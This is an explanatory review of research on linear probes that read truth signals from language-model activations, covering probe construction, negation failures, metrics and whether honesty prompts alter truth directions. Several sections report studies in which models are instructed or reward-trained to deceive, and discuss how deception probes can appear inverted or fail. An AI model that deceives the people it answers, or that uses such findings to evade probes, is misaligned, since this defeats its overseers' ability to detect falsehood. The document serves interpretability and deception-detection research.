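# Do language models' internal truth representations stay stable under truth-promoting prompts?

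## What is an internal truth representation, and how is it read?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. To do so, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and reworks them many times. These numbers differ between true and false sentences, so a small classifier that receives only the activations for "The city of Paris is in France." can often tell that the sentence is true. Researchers use "internal truth representation" to mean whatever in the activations lets the classifier succeed.

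Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The truth signal is the difference it detects between true and false statements. A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction in activation space, called the truth direction. Building a probe requires access to the activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models have between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and most of the test sentences are short statements of fact. The findings may not carry over to much larger models or to claims that take a paragraph to state.

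### One sentence on its way through the model

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta in which each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. This running total is called the residual stream, and "the activation at layer 12" means the total after twelve layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

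Attention in these models works only backwards, so the vector over "Paris" cannot contain information from "France" if "France" comes later in the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) conclude in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that if a model represents whether the whole sentence is true, it can do so only near the sentence's end, and a probe should therefore read there.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this by experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model two city statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled false one that put Chicago in Canada. Then they ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored all the activations. Finally they returned to the Chicago text and swapped in the stored activations one at a time, recording how far each swap pushed the model from FALSE towards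 TRUE. Swaps over the city's name mattered, as one would expect, and so did swaps at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. But swaps over the statement's last word and its full stop mattered too. Neither token differs between the two texts, so the activations there must carry something about the statement as a whole. Most later probing work reads at this spot. (LLaMA-2-70B showed the same pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations, so it is not a law.)

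The choice of layer is less settled. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, read LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues computed the same ratio for a wider set of tasks and found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks. Probes for simple facts are almost perfectly accurate in the early to middle layers, while probes for the correctness of sums become accurate in much later layers.

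### Three ways to build a probe

Logistic regression is the usual choice. Write h for an activation and μ for the average activation over the training statements. The probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the vector w until the outputs match the true/false labels as closely as possible. The function σ only maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, so everything learned in training is in w, which serves as the truth direction.

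A difference-of-means probe needs no training. Its direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones, and it predicts p(true) = σ(θ · h) on centred activations. Marks and Tegmark, who call this mass-mean probing, argue that it can estimate the direction in which a model represents truth better than logistic regression does. If another feature, such as sentence length, lies along a direction that partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression will tilt its direction w away from that feature to reduce errors on the training data. This makes w a good classifier but a poor estimate of the truth direction. For test data drawn from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark include this tilt by using σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, but they keep θ as the candidate truth direction.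 Two probes can therefore be equally accurate and point in noticeably different directions.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, dispenses with labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, which removes the trivial difference between the two words. Then they look for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions make this sum small:

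(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its opposite. It would also be zero for a probe that always output 0.5, so the other term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The formula doesn't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true", and for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half fell on each label, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

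CCS relies on the assumption that few features besides truth behave so consistently. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS formula equally well. In its experiments, CCS and similar methods picked up other prominent features of the text. This seriously weakens the case for using CCS to detect knowledge. Probes trained on labels avoid this particular problem, but they require somebody to know the right answers beforehand.

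### Test statements and scores

The standard datasets consist of sentences built from templates. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) published 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Marks and Tegmark added cleaner sets with negated and conjoined versions, and Bürger and colleagues extended those variants to six topics.

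| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Bhopal is in India. | true |
| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | true |
| Cities, conjoined | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and that the city of Oslo is in Peru. | false |
| Translations | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. | true |
| Translations, negated | The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'. | true |
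| Chemical elements | Indium has the symbol As. | false |

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to deny the probe easy clues. In the cities set, they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjoined set, each half is true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, which makes the whole sentence true half the time. The negated sets guard against confusing truth with plausible wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. For negated translations, the correlation between truth and the probability the model gives the text is −0.89, so a probe that tracked only plausible wording would fail badly on them.

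Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores false statements higher than true ones. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, while accuracy also depends on the score chosen as the cutoff between "true" and "false".

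A fair test also uses topics that were not in the probe's training data. Bürger and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that carry truth across topics, then trained a new probe on statements about cities. The new probe could still separate true from false in the city statements it was trained on, but it failed on other topics. Something specific to cities therefore correlates with truth in that dataset, and a probe that relied on it would still score well if it were tested only on more city statements.

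### From the first probes to a causal test

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations of two open models, using all topics but one for training and testing on the one left out. Average accuracy was 71% for the best of the five layers they tried in OPT-6.7b and 83% for the middle layer of LLaMA2-7b, where it ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. They suspected that the training text of such models contains a lot about cities and little about elements such as indium. To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels at random. The network then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not have been memorising everything.

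Within months, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that this method failed on negated statements. They rebuilt it on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and got similar results, with 81 to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the facts by inserting the word "not", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the un-negated versions of the same facts to the training data, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere.

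Marks and Tegmark replied with evidence beyond accuracy figures. In LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, they found that probes transferred better between datasets as the models grew. For the two larger models, a probe trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, even though the two kinds of statement share no obvious surface feature.

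A probe may find information that the model never uses, so they also ran a causal test, changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. They showed the model a false translation followed by "This statement is:" and added the truth direction to the activations near the end of the statement, scaled so that it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. They scored the effect from 0, where the answer doesn't change, to 1, where the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction learned from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85. In the reverse test, subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. The logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified translations about equally well.

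This is good evidence that the direction plays a part in how the model judges statements, but weaker evidence that it represents only truth. On the same model, a difference-of-means direction still scored 0.70 and 0.54 when it was learned from non-factual text that contrasted only likely and unlikely last words. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to how closely truth and likelihood correlate in the translations set, which is plausible, but they also list the result among those they could not explain.

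### Why "not" breaks a probe

Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They call the property of being affirmative or negated a statement's polarity, and they model each activation as a sum:

a ≈ μ(topic) + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

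A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. True and false statements differ along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative, so the probe learns that direction, but they differ along t_G − t_P when they are negated. How well the probe separates negated statements depends on the dot product of these two directions, (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P), which equals |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe works if t_G is longer than t_P, is useless if they are equally long, and reverses true and false if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which separated true from false statements of either polarity with an AUROC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B. With this balanced training, logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on held-out topics, difference of means 92.2% and CCS 84.8%.

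Later measurements fit this arithmetic well. Poulis and colleagues tracked the two directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%, and in layers 4 to 10 a probe trained on affirmative city statements has an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues chose, each direction accounts for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G accounts for more of the variance than t_P, and the same kind of probe classifies negated statements well. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed fact about how models store truth.

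Even at layer 12, the truth signal is a modest part of the activations. When Bürger and colleagues average out everything unrelated to truth, the two main components, which they identify with t_G and t_P, explain over 60% of the remaining variance. These components explain only about 10% of the raw variance. The variance ratio, which is the share of all the variance that lies along the truth direction, is one measure of how pronounced the signal is. It differs from the ratio Bürger and colleagues used to choose their layer, which divides the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them.

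### Four things that go by the name of truth

Much confusion in this literature comes from conflating four things. The first is whether the statement is true, which is a fact about the world and determines the statement's label.

A probe gives only indirect evidence of what the model represents about a statement. Marks and Tegmark concede that with simple, uncontroversial sentences they cannot tell "true" from "widely believed". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is right. If so, a probe would have difficulty distinguishing a correct answer from a falsehood produced by the same recall process.

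A probe's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the model's own answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that probe accuracy was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's generated answers. The size of that gap calls for some caution, since guessing gets a probe 50% and a free-form answer much less. In a cleaner comparison, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the front of the prompt. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

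The last is whether the model's own output is correct, which a separate line of work tries to predict from activations. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, such a probe should flag that answer as wrong. The difference matters when interpreting results. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the model is instructed to output. Under honest instructions, this label nearly coincides with the truth of the statement, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges about 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly. Under instructions to deceive, the target is the opposite label, and a probe can predict it well without directly indicating which statements are true.

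### Bare statements, honesty instructions and correctness questions

In most of the experiments so far, the model received only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The term "truth-promoting prompt" covers two kinds of prompt that emphasize truth.

To instruct the model to be honest, Long and colleagues use the prompt "You are an honest AI assistant and must always be truthful", followed by a request to assess the statement with only "True" or "False". Their neutral prompt makes the same request of "an AI assistant" but doesn't mention honesty. Comparing the two prompts therefore isolates the effect of the honesty wording. It doesn't measure the effect of asking for a verdict, because both prompts ask for one.

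A correctness question asks about the statement itself. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simple form: "Here is a statement:", then the sentence about Paris, then "Is the above statement correct?" In a model's internal representation of a bare statement, information about truth is mixed with information about the subject matter. The question was meant to make the truth-related structure more prominent and more consistent across subjects.

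Placing a question after the statement also changes the last token from the full stop after "France" to the question mark, or whatever comes just before the model's reply. For a probe that reads at the last token, both the position and the prompt have changed, so a change in its score could come from either.

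## How can a stable truth signal be told from one that is only amplified?

If adding a correctness question or an honesty instruction to a statement changes a probe's scores, we can see what kind of change it is by measuring how far each activation lies along the truth direction learned from bare statements. This gives each statement one score, and the scores form two clusters, one for true statements and one for false. The new prompt can change these clusters in four ways.

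A prompt can move the clusters of true and false statements by the same amount, which changes the midpoint between them (shift). Almost any added text will do this to some extent. A prompt can also change the distance between the two clusters' averages (gain), or how widely the statements in each cluster scatter around their average (noise). Finally, it can change the direction along which true and false statements differ (rotation), so the old direction captures only part of the difference, or none of it.

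A truth signal is only amplified if the signal and the noise grow in proportion, which makes true and false statements no easier to tell apart. It is stable if its direction stays the same, whatever its size. A prompt could therefore enlarge the signal without changing its direction, or produce a larger signal in a different direction. A probe retrained under the new prompt would do well in both cases.

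Published measurements often cover only part of this. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, come closest to covering all of it. They have a model support or refute a claim, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each claim, they subtract the activation that leads to the false reply from the one that leads to the true reply, and compare the resulting vectors with and without the passage. The angle between the vectors measures rotation, and the change in length measures gain. But they don't divide the length by the scatter within each class, so a longer vector could reflect amplification alone.

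Long and colleagues measure the distance between the average activation under an honesty instruction and the average under a neutral or deceptive one. This distance peaks in the middle layers, which they take as evidence that deceptive instructions reshape an "internal truth axis". But the distance only measures how far the average activation shifts. It could be large even if true and false statements differed in exactly the same way under both instructions.

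### Variance ratio, AUROC and cosine

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* defines the variance ratio as

R = V_θ / V_T, with V_θ = θᵀΣθ / |θ|² and V_T = trace(Σ).

Here θ is the difference-of-means direction under a given prompt, and Σ is the covariance of all activations under that prompt, true and false together. V_θ is the variance along θ, and the trace is the total variance across all dimensions.

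Along θ, let Δ be the distance between the two class averages and s the standard deviation within each class. With equal numbers of true and false statements, V_θ = s² + Δ²/4. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) states the general form of this textbook identity. Because V_θ includes s², R rises with noise along the truth direction as well as with signal. R also rises when variance in other directions falls, for instance because a prompt makes the representations of statements about different subjects more similar.

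AUROC depends on gain and noise in another way. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, draw one true and one false statement at random. The difference between their scores averages Δ and has standard deviation s√2, because the two sources of noise add up. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. Only the ratio Δ/s matters, so amplification cannot change it. The bell-curve assumption seems safe enough, since Ying and colleagues find that it largely holds for the activations they test.

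Rotation is measured separately, usually by the cosine between the old and new truth directions, θ₁·θ₂ / (|θ₁||θ₂|). The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a value of 0.3 indicates far more overlap than expected by chance.

A low cosine is nevertheless a poor guide to whether a probe will still work. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a probe's weights along the others affect the cosine but hardly affect any score. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by weighting the cosine of two probes w₁ and w₂ by the covariance of the test data:

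cos_Σ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Across truth datasets, this version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The correction works better for logistic-regression probes than for difference-of-means probes, for which Ying and colleagues found that it explained 79%.

A model may also represent truth along more than one direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe orthogonal to their first, and it still performed better than chance. Probes trained under two different prompts can therefore have a cosine similarity near zero even when both signals are present under both prompts.

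### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and were calculated from assumed values. The class averages start at +1 and −1, with a spread of 1 within each class, so the variance along the truth direction is 1² + 2²/4 = 2. The variance along all other directions totals 25.6. R is therefore 2/27.6, or 0.072, and AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The frozen probe labels a statement true if its score is above 0. For the rotation, the spread within each class is assumed to be 1 along the new direction as well.

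| Change to the activations | Class averages | Spread | R | AUROC, retrained probe | AUROC, frozen probe | Accuracy, frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, −1 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Averages and spread multiplied by 1.5 | +1.5, −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Averages moved apart | +1.87, −1.87 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 97% |
| Averages moved apart, direction rotated by 80° | +1.87, −1.87 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.996 | 0.68 | 63% |
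| Both classes moved by +2 | +3, +1 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 58% |
| Other variance cut to 11.4 | +1, −1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Spread cut to 0.53 | +1, −1 | 0.53 | 0.048 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 97% |

R measures how prominent the truth direction is compared with everything else in the activations, not how reliably a probe can detect truth. R doubles in four of these cases, but in two of them truth is no easier to detect than before, and in the rotated case the old probe barely works. When only the spread shrinks, R falls by a third even though the classes separate much better.

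Poulis and colleagues find the same gap in real activations. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth direction holds 17% of the variance for statements about cities and only 1% for one-step sums, yet probes separate true from false well in both. The ratio is still useful because it correlates with accuracy on new topics across different wordings of a correctness question, and because a prominent direction is easier to find without labels.

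In the rotated case, the distance between the averages along the frozen probe's direction is only 3.74 × cos 80°, or 0.65. With a rotation of 45°, the probe's AUROC would still have been 0.97, so a frozen probe can keep a high score through a considerable rotation if the gain has grown enough. This is a good reason to report the cosine alongside the AUROC.

The shift doesn't change the ranking of the statements, but the false ones now average +1, and the probe labels 84% of them true. Researchers who report only AUROC would miss these errors, while those who report only accuracy might conclude that the truth signal had faded.

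### Frozen, recentred and retrained probes

The most informative test compares three ways of reading truth under the new prompt: with a probe trained on bare statements, with the same probe after recentring (subtracting the average activation under the new prompt), and with a new probe trained under that prompt. If recentring restores the accuracy, the problem was shift. If the original probe still ranks statements badly and only retraining helps, the direction has probably rotated. If the new probe does badly too, truth has become harder to read with a linear probe.

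Recentring needs no labels, but it needs a balanced set of true and false statements. If nine out of ten statements in the worked example were true, the average score would be +0.8 instead of 0, and subtracting it would put the threshold in the wrong place. With balanced data, recentring removes unwanted differences well. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses it to remove the difference caused by whether a prompt ends in "Yes" or "No".

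*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives an example from a related concept, sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained to distinguish kinds of sycophancy in prompts with a persona performed at chance on prompts without one. It performed well above chance once each set of activations was standardised by its own mean and standard deviation. The recovery was only partial, which is consistent with a rotation, since centring can't undo one.

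Retraining probes can also mislead, as Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a small game. The system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the bit on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, using Llama-3.1-8B under 14 wordings of the system prompt. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings reversed the truth signal. A single frozen probe, trained under a fifteenth wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations.

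For one wording, the retrained and frozen probes both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Much of the apparent change in the model was therefore a change in the probe. Freezing the probe isn't always better, though. In the same study, a direction learned from prompts that stated the bit fell to 0.282 when one model had to infer the bit from a comparison, while retrained probes reached 1.000. The game also differs greatly from a test of factual knowledge, because a probe for a stated bit may only be detecting a copy of the prompt. Even so, these results are a convincing reason to report frozen and retrained probes side by side.

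A retrained probe also needs a check against overfitting. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrains its probes on medical answers with shuffled correct/incorrect labels. AUROC averaged 0.49 over all layers, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the real labels. But the best layer with shuffled labels reached 0.62, so a study that picks its best layer after seeing the results should compare it with the best layer from the shuffled labels.

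Failure to train a probe does not prove that the activations lack the information it was meant to detect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) attributes such failures to the probe and its training, and warns against drawing that conclusion.

### New topics and negated statements

A frozen probe that still works when a correctness question is added shows only that the old direction still separates true statements from false ones. Researchers should therefore run the usual test on unseen topics and sentence forms, with and without the question. Amplification alone would not change how well a probe transfers between topics, because it changes neither the ranking of the statements nor the angle between the topics' truth directions. If a probe trained on cities does better on chemical elements when the question is added to both, the question has done more than amplify the signal.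 *Prompt-Guided Internal States* and Poulis and colleagues both ran this test with correctness questions.

Shift can also interfere when the topic changes. The model that Bürger and colleagues fit to the activations gives each topic its own average, so a threshold learned on statements about cities may be wrong for statements about chemical elements, even if the truth direction is the same. Reporting AUROC separately for each topic or recentring each topic avoids this problem.

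Testing negated statements can show whether a prompt has strengthened the polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true only for affirmative statements, without changing the general truth direction. That would raise both R and AUROC on affirmative statements but lower AUROC on negated ones, possibly towards 0. The two kinds of statement need separate scores because, in a mixed test set, a perfect result on one and a perfectly reversed result on the other could average to near chance.

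*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that the direction learned from affirmative statements lies closer to the general truth direction in more capable models. These models may therefore pass the negation test with or without the truth-promoting question, so passing is weaker evidence that the question had an effect.

### Control prompts and the final token

A correctness question adds words, and any added words may change the activations. Comparing the question only with the bare statement therefore does not separate the effect of asking about truth from the effect of adding text. A control prompt should have the same length and layout as the question but not mention truth. Poulis and colleagues replaced "Is the following correct?" with either "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." Both controls also changed the truth direction, though less than the question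 did, so comparisons without such a control will tend to overstate the effect of asking about truth.

Long and colleagues' neutral prompt is shorter than their honest one. A closer match for the honesty instruction might tell the model that it is "a punctual AI assistant and must always be concise". Both this control and the use of several like it are proposals.

Testing only one wording for each prompt condition is hardly enough. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to show whether a model detects that someone is testing it. Each direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on ordinary prompts. Across ten small open models, two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for two directions built from different wordings. The choice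 of wording also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested.

Truth directions should be less fragile than this, because the true and false statements share one prompt, and subtracting their averages cancels much of the prompt's effect. Measuring how much less requires testing a range of wordings on both sides of the comparison.

A difference in the final token could also affect the comparison. Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop, so that the question prompt ended in the same token as the bare statement. This made little difference to the result, so the punctuation mark itself doesn't explain it. The two positions still differ, because the model is about to give a verdict after "Answer." but not after a bare statement ending in "France."

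Placing the question before the statement solves part of the problem, because both versions can then end with the statement's own full stop. It also allows the question to affect the reading at that full stop. Tokens can't attend to later text, so if the question comes after the statement, a reading at the statement's full stop will show no effect of the question, whatever the model does with it later. Researchers who compare several models should also define the reading position by its role in the prompt. Jayabahu notes that the standard text before a reply takes several tokens in Llama models and fewer in Gemma models, so "three tokens before the reply" can refer to different parts of the prompt.

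### Separating truth from the answer

When the prompt asks whether a statement is correct, a strong signal may only mean that the probe detects the word the model is about to write. None of the tests so far can rule this out. The right answer is "Yes" for every true statement, whatever its topic and whether or not it contains "not", so a probe that detects the upcoming "Yes" would also transfer to new topics and work on negated statements.

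*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* examines models that reason in writing before they answer. When a model was about to mention a candidate other than its final answer, probes recovered that candidate much more accurately than the final answer. The paper recommends training probes for both targets at the same position and showing that the one for the final answer still performs well.

One remedy, used in the main version of Jayabahu's game, is to randomize the letters and their meanings in each conversation. The user's message sets the code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so the letter the model should write doesn't reveal the bit by itself. In a version of Mistral-7B trained on the game, probes could read both the bit and the letter from the last layer, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.975 respectively.

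For a correctness question, the equivalent would be to ask the model to answer "K" if the statement is correct and "L" if it isn't, and to swap the letters for half of the statements. A probe trained on both halves could not succeed by detecting the letter. No study discussed here has done this for factual statements under a truth-promoting prompt, though it would take little effort.

The swap separates truth from the word, but the model's verdict still matches the truth whenever the model judges correctly. Separating truth from the verdict requires statements that the model gets wrong, or instructions to give the opposite verdict.

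In the game, the true bit always equals the answer the model should give to allies, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. With rivals the two are opposites, so the AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus the AUROC for the other. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the last layer, which looks as if the model had inverted the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. That probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive ones, which researchers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

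### Changing the activations

The tests above all measure what a probe can detect, but testing whether the model uses the signal requires an intervention. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies what models encode about cause and effect, intervenes in two ways. The first removes the component of the activation along the probe's directions. The second replaces a single number, the activation's position along such a direction, with the value from a paired prompt and checks whether the answer flips between "Yes" and "No".

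With truth-promoting prompts, one could replace the activation's value along a truth direction with its value from the false version of the same statement. One would do this along the direction learned from bare statements, then along the direction learned with a correctness question in the prompt, and compare how often the model's verdict changes. If both directions work equally well, the signal is stable in a stronger sense than any probe score can establish. Marks and Tegmark's intervention with directions from bare city statements comes closest, but their prompt contained solved examples instead of a correctness question, and the side-by-side comparison of the two directions is still a proposal.

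Such experiments are easy to misread without controls. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), adding random directions of the same strength changed 35% of deceptive responses on average, so a 40% success rate for a truth direction would mean very little. The choice of text also affects the results. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), one probe-based direction for sentiment changed the output 76 to 100% as strongly as the difference of means when the probe used longer reviews than the intervention did, but only 22 to 54% as strongly when both used the same text.

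A more accurate probe doesn't necessarily yield a better intervention. When Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceive and added different amounts of two directions at layer 32, the direction that read the true bit more accurately had less effect on the answers. In trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the more accurate direction and from 16% to 93% with the less accurate one. Even the larger effect doesn't prove that the model was using truth, because adding the same vector on every trial may just favour one answer. Swapping values between paired statements is a more convincing test, since it should turn "Yes" into "No" for one statement and "No" into "Yes" for the other.

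## Does telling a model to be truthful change its truth signal?

Telling a model to be truthful probably doesn't change its truth signal much, but the closest experiment didn't measure the signal itself. Long and colleagues gave open models the same statements under an honesty instruction, a neutral prompt and a deceptive prompt. The honesty instruction and the neutral prompt led to nearly the same average activations and, in most cases, nearly the same answers. The deceptive prompt changed both considerably.

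### The prompts, statements and models

All three prompts request a verdict of "True" or "False", so comparing them shows the effect of the surrounding wording but not of the request itself. The deceptive prompt addresses a dishonest assistant that "must always be deceptive" and instructs the model to assess the statement "incorrectly". The honesty instruction tells the model to assess it "correctly", so it is a reminder to be accurate as well as honest. The neutral prompt uses neither word.

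Long and colleagues tested seven kinds of statement. Four are plain statements, negations, conjunctions and disjunctions ("either … or") on the six topics that Bürger and colleagues used. The other three are number comparisons and two less tidy collections. CommonClaim has 4,450 claims generated by GPT-3, such as "Crazy ants have taken over Cape Canaveral." CounterFact has 31,960 statements about less familiar facts, such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish."

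Seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024, answered the prompts. Long and colleagues studied the activations of only two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and read them at the last token before the answer.

### Comparing prompts with a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activation as a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature values f(x), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

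x ≈ W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching feature value sets how much of that direction to add. Training favours reconstructing the activation accurately with few non-zero feature values, which encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a type of request. Long and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders with about 128,000 features per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma.

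For each prompt and layer, they averaged the feature values over a whole dataset. They compared these averages by distance, cosine similarity and overlap, which is the number of features active under both prompts divided by the number active under at least one.

In Llama, the cosine similarity between the honesty instruction and the neutral prompt stayed above 0.95 at every layer, and the overlap stayed above 0.80. Both measures fell sharply from layer 10 to layer 16 when the honesty instruction was compared with the deceptive prompt, and the distance between those two peaked at layer 16. Simple city statements and CommonClaim showed the same pattern. In Gemma, the deceptive prompt had its largest effect around layer 21, and the honesty instruction again differed little from the neutral prompt.

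The Gemma result matters because the Llama autoencoder was trained on the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. If instruction training created features that respond to honesty instructions, the Llama autoencoder may miss them and could understate the difference between the prompts. The Gemma autoencoder was trained on the instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't have this problem.

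Long and colleagues also looked for the individual features that differed most between the honesty instruction and the deceptive prompt. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honesty instruction, and one at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive prompt. They describe such features as a compact "honesty subspace". But a feature that merely detected the word "dishonest" earlier in the prompt would show the same pattern, and Long and colleagues didn't test whether changing any features changed the model's answers.

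### Why similar averages don't settle the question

The truth signal is the difference in feature values between true and false statements, but these averages pool both kinds of statement. Suppose that under the neutral prompt, feature A is 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, while feature B is 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones. If the honesty instruction swaps the two features' values, both features still average 1, so the cosine and the overlap are both exactly 1 even though the truth signal has reversed.

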